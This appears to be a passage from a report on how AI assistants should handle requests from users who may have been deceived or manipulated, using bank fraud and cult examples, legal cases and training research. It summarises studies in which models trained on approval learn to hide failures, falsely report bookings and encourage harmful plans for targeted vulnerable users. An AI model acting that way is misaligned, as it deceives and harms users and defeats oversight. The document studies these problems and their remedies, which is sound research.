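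One objection takes the form of a dilemma. Either we can never recognise the cases where our values fail, and so have no hope of fixing them, or we can, and our values as a whole are working after all. But whether we recognise a failure can depend on when we look and whose case it is. Someone might fail to see what is happening during a year in a closed group but see it clearly after leaving, or see it at once when it happens to a friend. An assistant might then be able to help, although it would still have to explain why the later view deserves more trust.

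Dai's account of random answers doesn't fit the man very well, since choosing between family and a group of friends is a familiar human situation. But if he also cares about how people's values change, his values could still be mistaken by his own standard. The assistant could ask what he would think if another group praised his daughter whenever she gave it money, turned cold whenever she visited him, and became nearly her only company. If he says he would want someone to get her out, he already holds a standard that counts against what the group did to him. If he says he would be happy for her, the group may have changed that standard too, or he may never have held it.

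## Deciding whether to comply, ask, warn, delay or decline

An assistant that suspects a distortion doesn't have to choose between obeying and refusing. Here are the main responses, starting with the one that interferes least:

- Comply. This is right for most requests, because people usually know their own affairs better than an assistant does.
- Ask. If the assistant asks the woman on the phone whether someone told her to make the transfer, an honest answer could settle the matter in seconds. But the caller may have coached her to say no.
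- Warn. The assistant tells her that real banks don't ask customers to move money to a "safe account", then does as she decides. This can work even if she would have lied about the call.
- Delay. The caller relies on urgency, so time alone may help, and the assistant can use it to find out who owns the account. But a delay hurts anyone with a real deadline.
- Decline. This keeps the assistant out of the fraud even if she believes every word of the caller's story, but it puts the assistant's judgment ahead of hers.

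An assistant could go further and alert her bank or a relative against her wishes. That would expose her private affairs, so it should require much stronger evidence.

How much a refusal interferes also depends on what else the person can do. If the assistant declines, the woman can still open her bank's app and send the money herself. This makes the refusal easier to justify but less effective, since the caller will tell her to do that.

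Quietly changing a request is interference too, even when the change is well meant. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, discusses an example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should bring up the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI considers both ordering without comment and adding the note without asking to be mistakes.

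### When each response is worth its cost

Suppose that declining a sound request costs the woman £1,000, perhaps because she loses a deposit on a house, and that declining a fraudulent one saves her £20,000. If p is the chance of fraud, declining is better than complying when

p × £20,000 > (1 − p) × £1,000

This is true whenever p is above 4.8%. Now suppose that a question costs her £5 in time and annoyance, whether or not the request is sound, and prevents half of the losses from fraud. Asking is better than complying when

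p × £10,000 > £5

or whenever p is above 0.05%, which is 1 request in 2,000. An alarm that is right 4% of the time, like the one from the detector described earlier, therefore justifies a question but not a refusal. Asking after such an alarm saves £395 on average, while declining loses £160.

Even above 4.8%, declining may not be the best choice. It beats complying, but asking does better than declining until the chance of fraud reaches about 9%. A delay may do better than either. Suppose that holding the payment for a day costs £50 if the request is sound and prevents 80% of the losses if it isn't. The table shows the average gain from each response, compared with complying:

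| Chance of fraud | Ask | Delay | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £5 | −£34 | −£979 |
| 4% | £395 | £592 | −£160 |
| 25% | £2,495 | £3,963 | £4,250 |

With these figures, asking is best from 0.05% to about 0.7%, delaying from there to about 19%, and declining above that.

All of the costs are invented, and some would change if fraudsters adapted. If callers coached their victims so well that a question prevented only 5% of the losses, asking would be worthwhile only above 0.5%. Asking too often also makes questions less useful, because people start approving everything without reading it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the ways to be annoying and less useful.

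An assistant can also combine responses. It might ask a question and revise its estimate based on the answer before deciding whether to hold the payment. If the woman says her bank is on the line telling her to hurry, the chance of fraud is far above 19%.

The calculation works for her because everyone agrees that losing £20,000 to a thief would be bad for her. Nobody can do the same calculation for the man in the group, because which outcome counts as the loss depends on whether we use his old ranking or his new one.

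### Mill's bridge and soft paternalism

Even when the expected losses are clear, they don't settle what an assistant may do. Suppose the woman wants to put her £20,000 into a friend's restaurant, knowing that it will probably fail. An assistant that compared expected losses would decline, but most people would say the money is hers to lose. Anthropic agrees, and wants Claude to express concern about a risky personal venture but respect that the decision belongs to the person.

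In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives an example of when stopping someone is compatible with respecting their choices. A man is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. The same reasoning applies to the woman, who doesn't desire to give her savings to a thief, but not to the restaurant investor, who knows the risk and wants to invest anyway.

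Mill added that if harm is possible but not certain, people should only warn the man, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think properly. Assistants are rarely certain and usually have time to speak, so Mill's example supports warning the woman much more readily than refusing her, although fear may have left her agitated enough for his exception to apply.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended soft paternalism, which allows interference with a person's self-regarding choice only if the choice isn't substantially voluntary, or if temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism would also protect competent adults from choices they make voluntarily. Feinberg was writing about what the criminal law may forbid, but the distinction also applies to assistants. A soft paternalist can delay the woman's transfer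 to find out whether she knows who owns the account, but has to let her send the money if she knows and still wants to.

Feinberg also thought that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that we should require more of it when a choice is riskier or harder to undo. On this view, the man can give the group £50 without anyone asking questions, but an assistant may look more closely when he gives it everything he has. But if the standard keeps rising with the risk, a sufficiently foolish choice will never count as voluntary enough, and soft paternalism will forbid the same things as hard paternalism. To avoid this, Feinberg's account needs some level of voluntariness that is enough for any choice, however bad.

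### "You were manipulated"

Soft paternalism is also open to abuse, because almost anyone can say that a choice they dislike isn't voluntary. Parents whose daughter marries outside their religion may say that her husband has brainwashed her. Governments say that foreign agents have misled protesters. The accusation is hard to answer, because someone who had been manipulated would deny it too.

This is a serious objection to letting an AI system act on suspicions of manipulation, but designers can make the excuse harder to misuse:

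- The assistant should need evidence about how the person came to want something, and shouldn't count its own dislike of the choice as evidence.
- It should apply the same test to choices it would welcome. If the man's relatives kept him in a house for a month and praised him whenever he criticised the group, his decision to leave it would deserve the same scrutiny as his decision to join.
- It should tell him what it suspects and why, so that he can reply.
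- Any delay should have an end. Once he has had some time and a chance to talk to someone outside the group, his decision should stand.

The last safeguard means that an assistant will sometimes carry out a request that results from manipulation. I can't think of anything in soft paternalism that avoids this, except letting the assistant keep refusing until the man agrees with it.

### Whether an obedient robot does better

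In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. They compared a robot that always follows the latest order with one that uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants, and disobeys orders that seem not to serve that. They showed that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their wants correctly can always do better than an obedient one. This advantage comes only from disobeying, so an owner who insists on full obedience gives it up.

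The result depends on the robot having the right model of the person. When the model left out something the person cared about, the inferring robot could do worse than the obedient one. An assistant that thinks the woman cares only about her bank balance would try to stop her paying for her brother's operation. Adding irrelevant features did less harm, because it made the robot more likely to obey. The researchers also suggested that if a robot would disobey from the start, before it has learned much about its owner, its model is probably wrong and it should go back to following orders.

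They concluded that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. That is sensible for ordinary mistakes, which their model treats as random slips that tend to cancel out over many orders. But the caller's lies all push the woman in one direction, and the caller hopes the assistant will fall back on obedience. Their conclusion gives an assistant good reason to doubt its own theories about what its user wants, but much weaker reason to ignore specific evidence of fraud.

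### What a bank owes a deceived customer

Banks have faced the woman's problem for years, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court decided what they owe customers like her. Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023) recounts how fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp that she urgently needed to move her money to "safe accounts". She told Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to the judgment, the bank phoned her before each payment and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

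She argued that Barclays should have noticed the signs of fraud and held the payments. The High Court ruled for the bank, but the Court of Appeal held that a bank could in principle owe its customers such a duty. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the bank's appeal. The Global Legal Post's *Barclays succeeds in major UK Supreme Court bank transfer fraud decision* quotes Lord Leggatt as calling it a basic duty of a bank to make payments in compliance with its customer's instructions.

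English law requires a bank to hold back a payment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent, such as a company director, is using the customer's account to defraud the customer. But such an agent isn't passing on the customer's wishes, whereas Philipp gave the order herself. egalegal's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC [2023] UKSC 25* adds that the bank might have had the right to disobey her, though it had no duty to. According to Travers Smith, a law firm, the court also let her continue with a separate claim that Barclays was too slow to try to recall the money.

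The ruling treats a customer's apparent preference as authoritative even when it is based on a lie. The court was deciding what a bank's contract required, not what would be best for victims. Lord Leggatt said that whether victims should bear these losses was a question of social policy for regulators, the government and Parliament.

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the cost split between the firms that sent and received the money. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to a customer whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves. The rules cover only payments within the UK, so they wouldn't have helped Philipp.

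Since 30 October 2024, a firm has also been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs the time to investigate. It generally has to tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything the customer can do to help. It must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. Previously, the money normally had to arrive by the end of the next business day.

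The power to delay closely resembles Feinberg's temporary interference. It requires evidence, it ends on a fixed date, and the customer learns the reason for it. Because of the refund rules, the threshold for declining depends on whose losses we count. If the woman expects to get 80% of her money back, stopping a fraudulent payment saves her only £4,000, so declining is in her own interest only if the chance of fraud is above 20%. The payment firms would bear the other £16,000, and if we include their loss, the threshold is still 4.8%. The company that makes her assistant would normally bear none of the loss, so it has less financial reason than her bank to build an assistant that checks.

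### Undue influence and independent advice

The English doctrine of undue influence also applies to the man's case. It lets a court undo a gift even if the giver fully understood it. Lord Eldon explained in 1807 that the issue was what had produced the donor's intention to give, not whether she had known what she was doing.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) closely resembles the man's case. A woman joined a religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it nearly everything she had. Its rules forbade the sisters to seek advice from outsiders without the superior's permission. The Court of Appeal held that she could have recovered what was left of her property because of the sisterhood's influence over her and her lack of independent advice, even though it didn't find that anyone had pressured her into giving. But the majority decided that she had waited too long, because she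 sued about six years after leaving.

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords set out when a court should infer undue influence and how to guard against it. A court should infer it when someone places trust and confidence in another person and then makes a transaction that calls for explanation. Giving a religious leader one's life savings calls for explanation, unlike giving them a small present. The person who benefits must then supply an innocent explanation, or the court may set the transaction aside.

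The cases in *Etridge* mostly involved wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The Lords decided that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to do this, even if nothing seems wrong. It should contact her directly and ask for written confirmation that a solicitor has advised her. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain in plain language what she could lose, and make clear that she has a choice. If she still wants to sign, she normally can. But if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her, the solicitor should stop acting for her.

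An assistant could follow much the same procedure with the man. It could treat any gift of most of his savings to one recipient as a reason to take precautions, whatever it thinks of the group. It could then suggest that he see a solicitor alone, offer to book the appointment, and make the transfer afterward if he still wants it. Nobody has to decide whether his old or new ranking is authentic. The procedure also doesn't discriminate against unusual ways of life, because a novice monk would go through the same steps.

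Its weakness is that advice may not change anything. The Lords acknowledged that a person can fully understand a gift and still be acting under someone else's influence. A solicitor can tell the man what he already knows, and he can go straight back to the group and sign. English law partly makes up for this by letting him sue later, if he comes to see things differently and doesn't wait too long. An assistant can't undo a gift, which is a reason for it to suggest giving the money in stages.

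### How well corrections work

A warning helps only if people believe it. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's evidence over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

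Later experiments, including those in *Just the Facts*, suggest that these conversations correct mistaken beliefs mainly through the evidence they present. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with a human expert instead of an AI, and found no significant difference in how far the conversation reduced mistaken beliefs. An assistant may therefore not need special authority to correct its user, as long as it can give her good reasons.

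These results don't guarantee that the AI could correct the woman. The 20% fall in belief is an average, and most participants still believed their theory to some degree afterward. They also had no one on the phone giving them answers to everything the model said. But they had often held their beliefs for years, while she formed hers that afternoon and can test it by calling the number on her card.

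People can also keep relying on false information after it has been corrected. In a series of experiments, people first read that paint and gas cylinders in a closet were blamed for a warehouse fire, and later that the closet was empty. Many people remember the correction but still mention the paint and gas when asked what caused the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found in 1994 that the effect shrinks if the correction also offers another cause, such as evidence of arson. Without one, people seem to keep using the false explanation because they have nothing to replace it with.

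So the assistant should tell the woman that her account is safe and also describe how this kind of fraud works, which would explain everything the caller has told her.

The correction also doesn't have to convince her completely. Suppose she still thinks there is a 50% chance that thieves are in her account. She would expect to keep £10,000 by leaving the money where it is, so she will leave it as long as she thinks the new account is less than 50% likely to be safe. Lingering doubts matter more when a decision is close. Someone who has heard that a vaccine causes infertility may accept that the rumour is false and still feel uneasy enough to put off the appointment.

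### Manipulating someone back

If honest warnings sometimes fail, an assistant might do better by manipulating its user for her own good. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is about to message him that she is coming home. She knows what he did, and her friends have already given her every good reason to stay away. One friend considers telling her, falsely, that he is seeing someone else. The lie would probably work, and it might save her life.

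Many people would forgive the friend, and some would think the lie was right. But an assistant can do a lot without lying. It could show her what she wrote on the night she left and remind her how she felt. This isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account, because it moves her fear closer to what the danger warrants. Anthropic's rule for Claude is similar. Claude may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions, even with technically true statements.

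It is harder to tell what counts as manipulation when an assistant has to choose between accurate ways of saying something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon whose patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. Some philosophers say that deliberately choosing one framing isn't manipulative, because the surgeon has to say something, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must put one first. The entry's counterexample is a man on a crowded subway who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a job rival out the door. Similarly, an assistant that can't avoid influencing its user still shouldn't choose words because they best exploit the user's biases.

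Several reasons support holding an assistant to a stricter rule than the friend. The friend has known the woman for years, while the assistant might be acting on a mistaken picture of her relationship. An abusive partner often controls someone through lies and guilt, and an assistant that used the same methods would be another party managing her. If she found out, she might stop trusting it just when she needed help to leave again. Anthropic points out that because Claude talks with so many people, a lie that seems right in one case could still damage trust in it everywhere.

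It is also unclear how effective manipulation would be. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative instructions gave a model an advantage on finance but not on public policy, so a strict rule against manipulation will probably make models less effective in some areas. There may be a few cases where a lie would have saved someone whom the truth did not. But a company that permits such lies has to trust its models to recognise those cases, and manipulators would have a reason to make ordinary cases look like them.

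### What a good assistant would do

Rules about honesty and delay don't come from any particular user's preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system's standards in general shouldn't either. They argue that the system should follow norms appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A system that only pays invoices would follow norms specific to that task. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

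This approach fits the bank call well. A good human bookkeeper who received the woman's order would phone her, and might ask her to call the bank, without working out a theory of her underlying preferences. The approach also gives the assistant something to do in the man's case, where theories of preference give no answer. A family solicitor can treat him properly without knowing which of his rankings is authentic, by making sure he gets advice alone and has time to think.

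But existing roles set different standards. In *Philipp*, the bank's role was to carry out the order, whereas *Etridge* requires a solicitor to probe the client's decision and sometimes decline to act. A general-purpose assistant acts as a banker, a secretary and a confidant in the same afternoon, and its role is too new to have settled norms. Those norms will be hard to negotiate because banks, AI companies, worried families and religious groups want different rules for when an assistant may delay a gift.

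For now, AI companies mostly write the norms themselves. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI doesn't want its models to go further and pursue their own view of what benefits humanity. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey on that basis would make OpenAI the judge of morality at a very broad level.

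The new Spec addresses paternalism. OpenAI tells its models not to follow instructions merely literally, but also not to decide privately what someone "really" wants. In passages that thezvi quotes, a model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can raise these points when appropriate. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. It can use its guess about someone's informed preference to choose what to tell them, but not to act in their place. For example, it could tell the woman that she would probably cancel the transfer if she knew who owned the account, but it couldn't act as if she had already cancelled it.

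Anthropic relies more on judgment. It asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, whether the person consented, and how vulnerable they are. It doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks. Claude can decline as a conscientious objector, which means being open that it isn't helping. Claude therefore has clear grounds for refusing to empty the woman's account if she insists after a warning. OpenAI's rules may lead to the same result, since another of its five values is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

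OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions in web pages and documents by default, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat them as information rather than commands. This protects against a fraudster who hides an order in an email, but it doesn't protect the woman, because she types the caller's order herself and the AI treats it as her own request.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a more useful example. A user has authorised a model to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if the supplier's bank details change, because fraudsters often begin by asking for such a change. The rule is good, but the case is easy because, unlike the woman, the user never approved the new account. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

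Under OpenAI's approach, if a user asks the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with a rule that is at least difficult to undo. The man might have wanted such a rule before he joined the group. If he had told his assistant never to let him give away more than £1,000 in a month, OpenAI's approach would let him cancel the limit with one message, which a group member could dictate.

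A designer could instead make such limits slow to remove. British gamblers can use a service called GAMSTOP to block themselves from licensed gambling sites for at least six months, and they can't reverse this early. A limit on large gifts might take a month to lift. The man could still make the gift after the delay if he kept wanting to, and the assistant would be following his own earlier instruction rather than its opinion of the group. But the limit would help only people who had thought to set one, and few people expect to need protection from someone they haven't met.

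Current models don't always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

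## Training and testing a system whose users may be misled

A company can write a good rule for the bank call and still train a model that breaks it, because part of the training rewards whatever people approve of.

An AI assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Some companies also learn from the thumbs up or thumbs down that users give. Developers now use other training material too, including text that models generate from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

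### How a false belief becomes a reward

Suppose the woman's assistant shows her two answers while the caller is still on the line. One makes the transfer, and the other declines and warns her about fraud. If the warning doesn't change her mind, she expects to keep £19,600 with the first answer and £1,000 with the second. She will prefer the transfer 99% of the time, according to the choice formula used earlier with the same invented setting. The preference model then learns to score the transfer highly, because her rating contains no information about her mistake over who owned the account.

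Victims of this fraud are rare, but their ratings can still affect a model because it can learn to behave differently in different conversations. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests come from victims, and that 60 of those mention a "safe account", as do five legitimate requests. Victims then make up 60 of the 65 people who rate conversations containing that phrase. A model trained on those ratings could learn that people who write about safe accounts like quick transfers.

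Paid raters are less likely to make this mistake, because nobody has just frightened them. But they will make it if they share the user's false belief, for example about a vaccine, or if the conversation doesn't contain the fact that matters.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from people who can't see everything an AI did. In their model, a person forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, then prefers whichever course of action looks better given that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the person saw everything. It therefore favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value:

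apparent value = Σ P(what happened | what the person saw) × value of what happened

In one example, an assistant installs two programs on a user's computer. The first always works and adds 1 point to the user's score. The second works half the time, adding 10 points if it works and subtracting 5 if it fails. The assistant can also hide the error message when the second program fails, which subtracts another point. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant never tried to install it and a 50% chance that it hid a failure.

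A success is therefore worth 11 points in total, a reported failure −4, and a hidden failure −5. But when a failure is hidden, the user sees an even chance of 1 or −5, which averages −2.

| | Actual value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Report failures | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide failures | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Hiding failures is worse for the user but looks better to them, so the assistant learns to do it. Honest reporting looks better only if the user thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log hides a failure.

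Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant gains approval by making the user overestimate how well it did. They also describe overjustification, where the assistant serves the user worse to make a good impression, such as by printing a long log the user didn't want. They proved that if what people see depends only on what happened, any behaviour that RLHF rewards more than the best one must involve at least one of these faults.

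The formula doesn't depend on where a person's belief comes from, so it also covers beliefs that a fraudster planted. In the bank call, the assistant can win approval just by obeying, without hiding anything. An honest warning gets a good rating if it convinces the woman before she rates it, and a bad one if it doesn't, even if the warning is correct. Training on such ratings could teach an assistant to save its warnings for people who are easy to convince.

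A natural remedy is to tell the training method what the person believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. In three, the method found the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, which was the example above, the assistant still hid its failures, because the person's feedback was compatible with several accounts of what they valued, and hiding failures was better under some of them.

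### Models that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

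The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety training, even as three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Common tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem with the manipulative models, and detected no difference at all when only 2% of users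 were vulnerable.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that some of it was unrealistic. Their experiments show what can happen if a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do so. An assistant can learn to serve a wish it had no part in creating. The simulated drug users wanted the drugs before the conversation began, much as the woman already wants to make the transfer.

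Later work found a milder problem in a commercial system. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take over a user's judgment or confirm a doubtful belief. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and chose among them using one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This changed the rate of harmful answers little. Unlike raw approval in the 2024 experiments, this preference model didn't push the assistant toward harm, but it didn't reliably push it away from harm either.

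### Disempowerment in real conversations

In their main analysis, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI.

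Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of potential, from none to severe. An AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe. On a sample that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already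 thought, and seldom by inventing facts.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI wrote and then regretting it.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Ratings therefore miss harm that users don't notice, as with the woman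 on the phone, who would probably thank her assistant for its quick help.

The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they would miss a user who regretted a decision a month later and never mentioned it. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations over the year they covered, but this might be because different people were giving ratings or users had become more willing to discuss their troubles.

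The study also can't show how often assistants help outside manipulators. The woman's conversation on its own looks like a customer moving her own money, and the man's looks like someone making a gift and writing to his family. A classifier that reads only the conversation could rate either one "none".

### Rating an answer after its consequences

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a training method that works in three steps:

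1. A user talks with the assistant and makes a decision.
2. Another model simulates what happens next.
3. The user, or a model standing in for the user, sees the outcome and then rates the assistant.

The simulating model doesn't see what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises.

They tested this in an imaginary shop where only the assistant could see what each product offered. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers grew more satisfied during training while their purchases got worse. In one case, the assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models were 8K, when none were. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, the assistant told this customer the truth, and both satisfaction and the quality of purchases rose.

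Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the facts (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the facts (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence that later ratings help when the assistant misleads the user, but no outsider had lied to these shoppers. If the simulating model relied on what the woman said about her call, it would show her savings arriving safely, and she would approve. The simulation would have to include the fact that the caller owns the account.

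A company could instead wait for the real consequences. A month after a fraudulent transfer, most victims will know what happened, and their banks will have records of it. Waiting would correct many of the ratings for transfers the assistant made. It would work less well for transfers the assistant declined, because a woman who still has her money may never learn that the assistant saved it. Unless someone finds out who owned the receiving account and tells her, she might keep giving the assistant a bad rating for refusing.

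Waiting to ask the man for his rating doesn't settle his case, because the rating will probably depend on whether he has left the group by then. The choice of when to ask him is therefore also a choice of which of his rankings to train on.

### Asking what someone would prefer if a belief were false

Another remedy is to ask people what they would want if they turned out to be wrong. *Position* considers this a real but partial improvement on ordinary ratings.

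Suppose the woman rates the transfer twice, once on the assumption that the new account is safe and once on the assumption that a thief owns it. She gives it +10 in the first case and −10 in the second. If the developer weighted these ratings by her own belief that the account is 98% likely to be safe, the transfer would score

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−10) = 9.6

But if 90% of requests like hers turn out to be fraud, the developer could use that figure instead, and the transfer would score

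0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

The assistant would learn the opposite lesson from the same two ratings. In Jeffrey's terms, the woman supplies the utilities, u, and the developer replaces her probabilities, P, with better ones.

This method requires the developer to know which belief to ask about and how often it is false. People may also find the question hard to answer. *Position* objects that their existing beliefs can still influence their answers, and someone who has feared a vaccine for years may not be able to imagine that it is safe. It also objects that the method still treats accuracy as something people have to prefer, when it depends on the facts. The method does not help the man, because he has no false belief to ask about.

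### Training toward accuracy instead of approval

*Position* recommends that developers reward an assistant for competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, and judge this by results where possible. It says the assistant must not sacrifice accuracy, honesty or obedience to the law for better results. It proposes measuring accuracy partly with forecasting scores.

For payments, an assistant could estimate the chance that each one is fraudulent, and the developer could score the estimate once the truth was known. A common score is

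error = (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. If the woman's assistant puts the chance of fraud at 2%, its error is 0.96. If it puts the chance at 70%, its error is 0.09. Her approval doesn't come into it, so the caller can't improve the assistant's score by deceiving her.

Rewarding results is risky because lies sometimes produce good ones. *Position* points out that a patient may take a medicine more regularly if an assistant exaggerates how well it works. An assistant trained only on results could therefore learn to deceive people for their own good, so *Position* makes honesty a constraint rather than one goal to weigh against others.

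The proposal hasn't been tested in an experiment, but its logic is sound for the bank call, because a false claim is just as false whether it came from the assistant or a stranger. The assistant still needs some way to check the claim, since a model that scores very well on general knowledge may still lack information about who owns a particular account. The assistant also needs a measure of success, which *Position* would take from the user's goal. For the woman, that measure is how much money she keeps. The man's goal is itself in dispute, and *Position* treats disputes over goals as value judgments that accuracy can't settle.

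The table compares the remedies. Only the first entry comes from an experiment, and the rest are inferences.

| Remedy | The assistant misled the user | An outsider gave the user false information | An outsider changed what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after simulated consequences | Helped shoppers | Helps only if the simulation contains the truth | Doesn't help while the user still approves |
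| Ratings after real consequences | Should help | Should help once the user finds out | Depends on when the user gives the rating |
| Asking about a false belief | Should help if someone picks the right belief | Should help if someone picks the right belief | Doesn't help |
| Training toward accuracy | Should help | Should help if the assistant can check the facts | Doesn't help |

### Testing with matched requests

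A developer can test an assistant on pairs of requests that differ only in whether someone manipulated the user. For example, two women each write, "Please move £20,000 to this new account today." One has a fraudster on the phone, while the other is buying a house and the account belongs to her solicitor. An assistant that acts on the message alone will treat both women the same way and fail one of them. To get both cases right, an assistant has to ask questions or check the account.

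The simulated users should therefore withhold some facts until the assistant asks, and some victims should lie about the call because the fraudster has coached them. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar process at banks. When a payment looks suspicious, staff contact the customer, who gradually reveals how the scammer first got in touch, who they claimed to be, and what payment they asked for.

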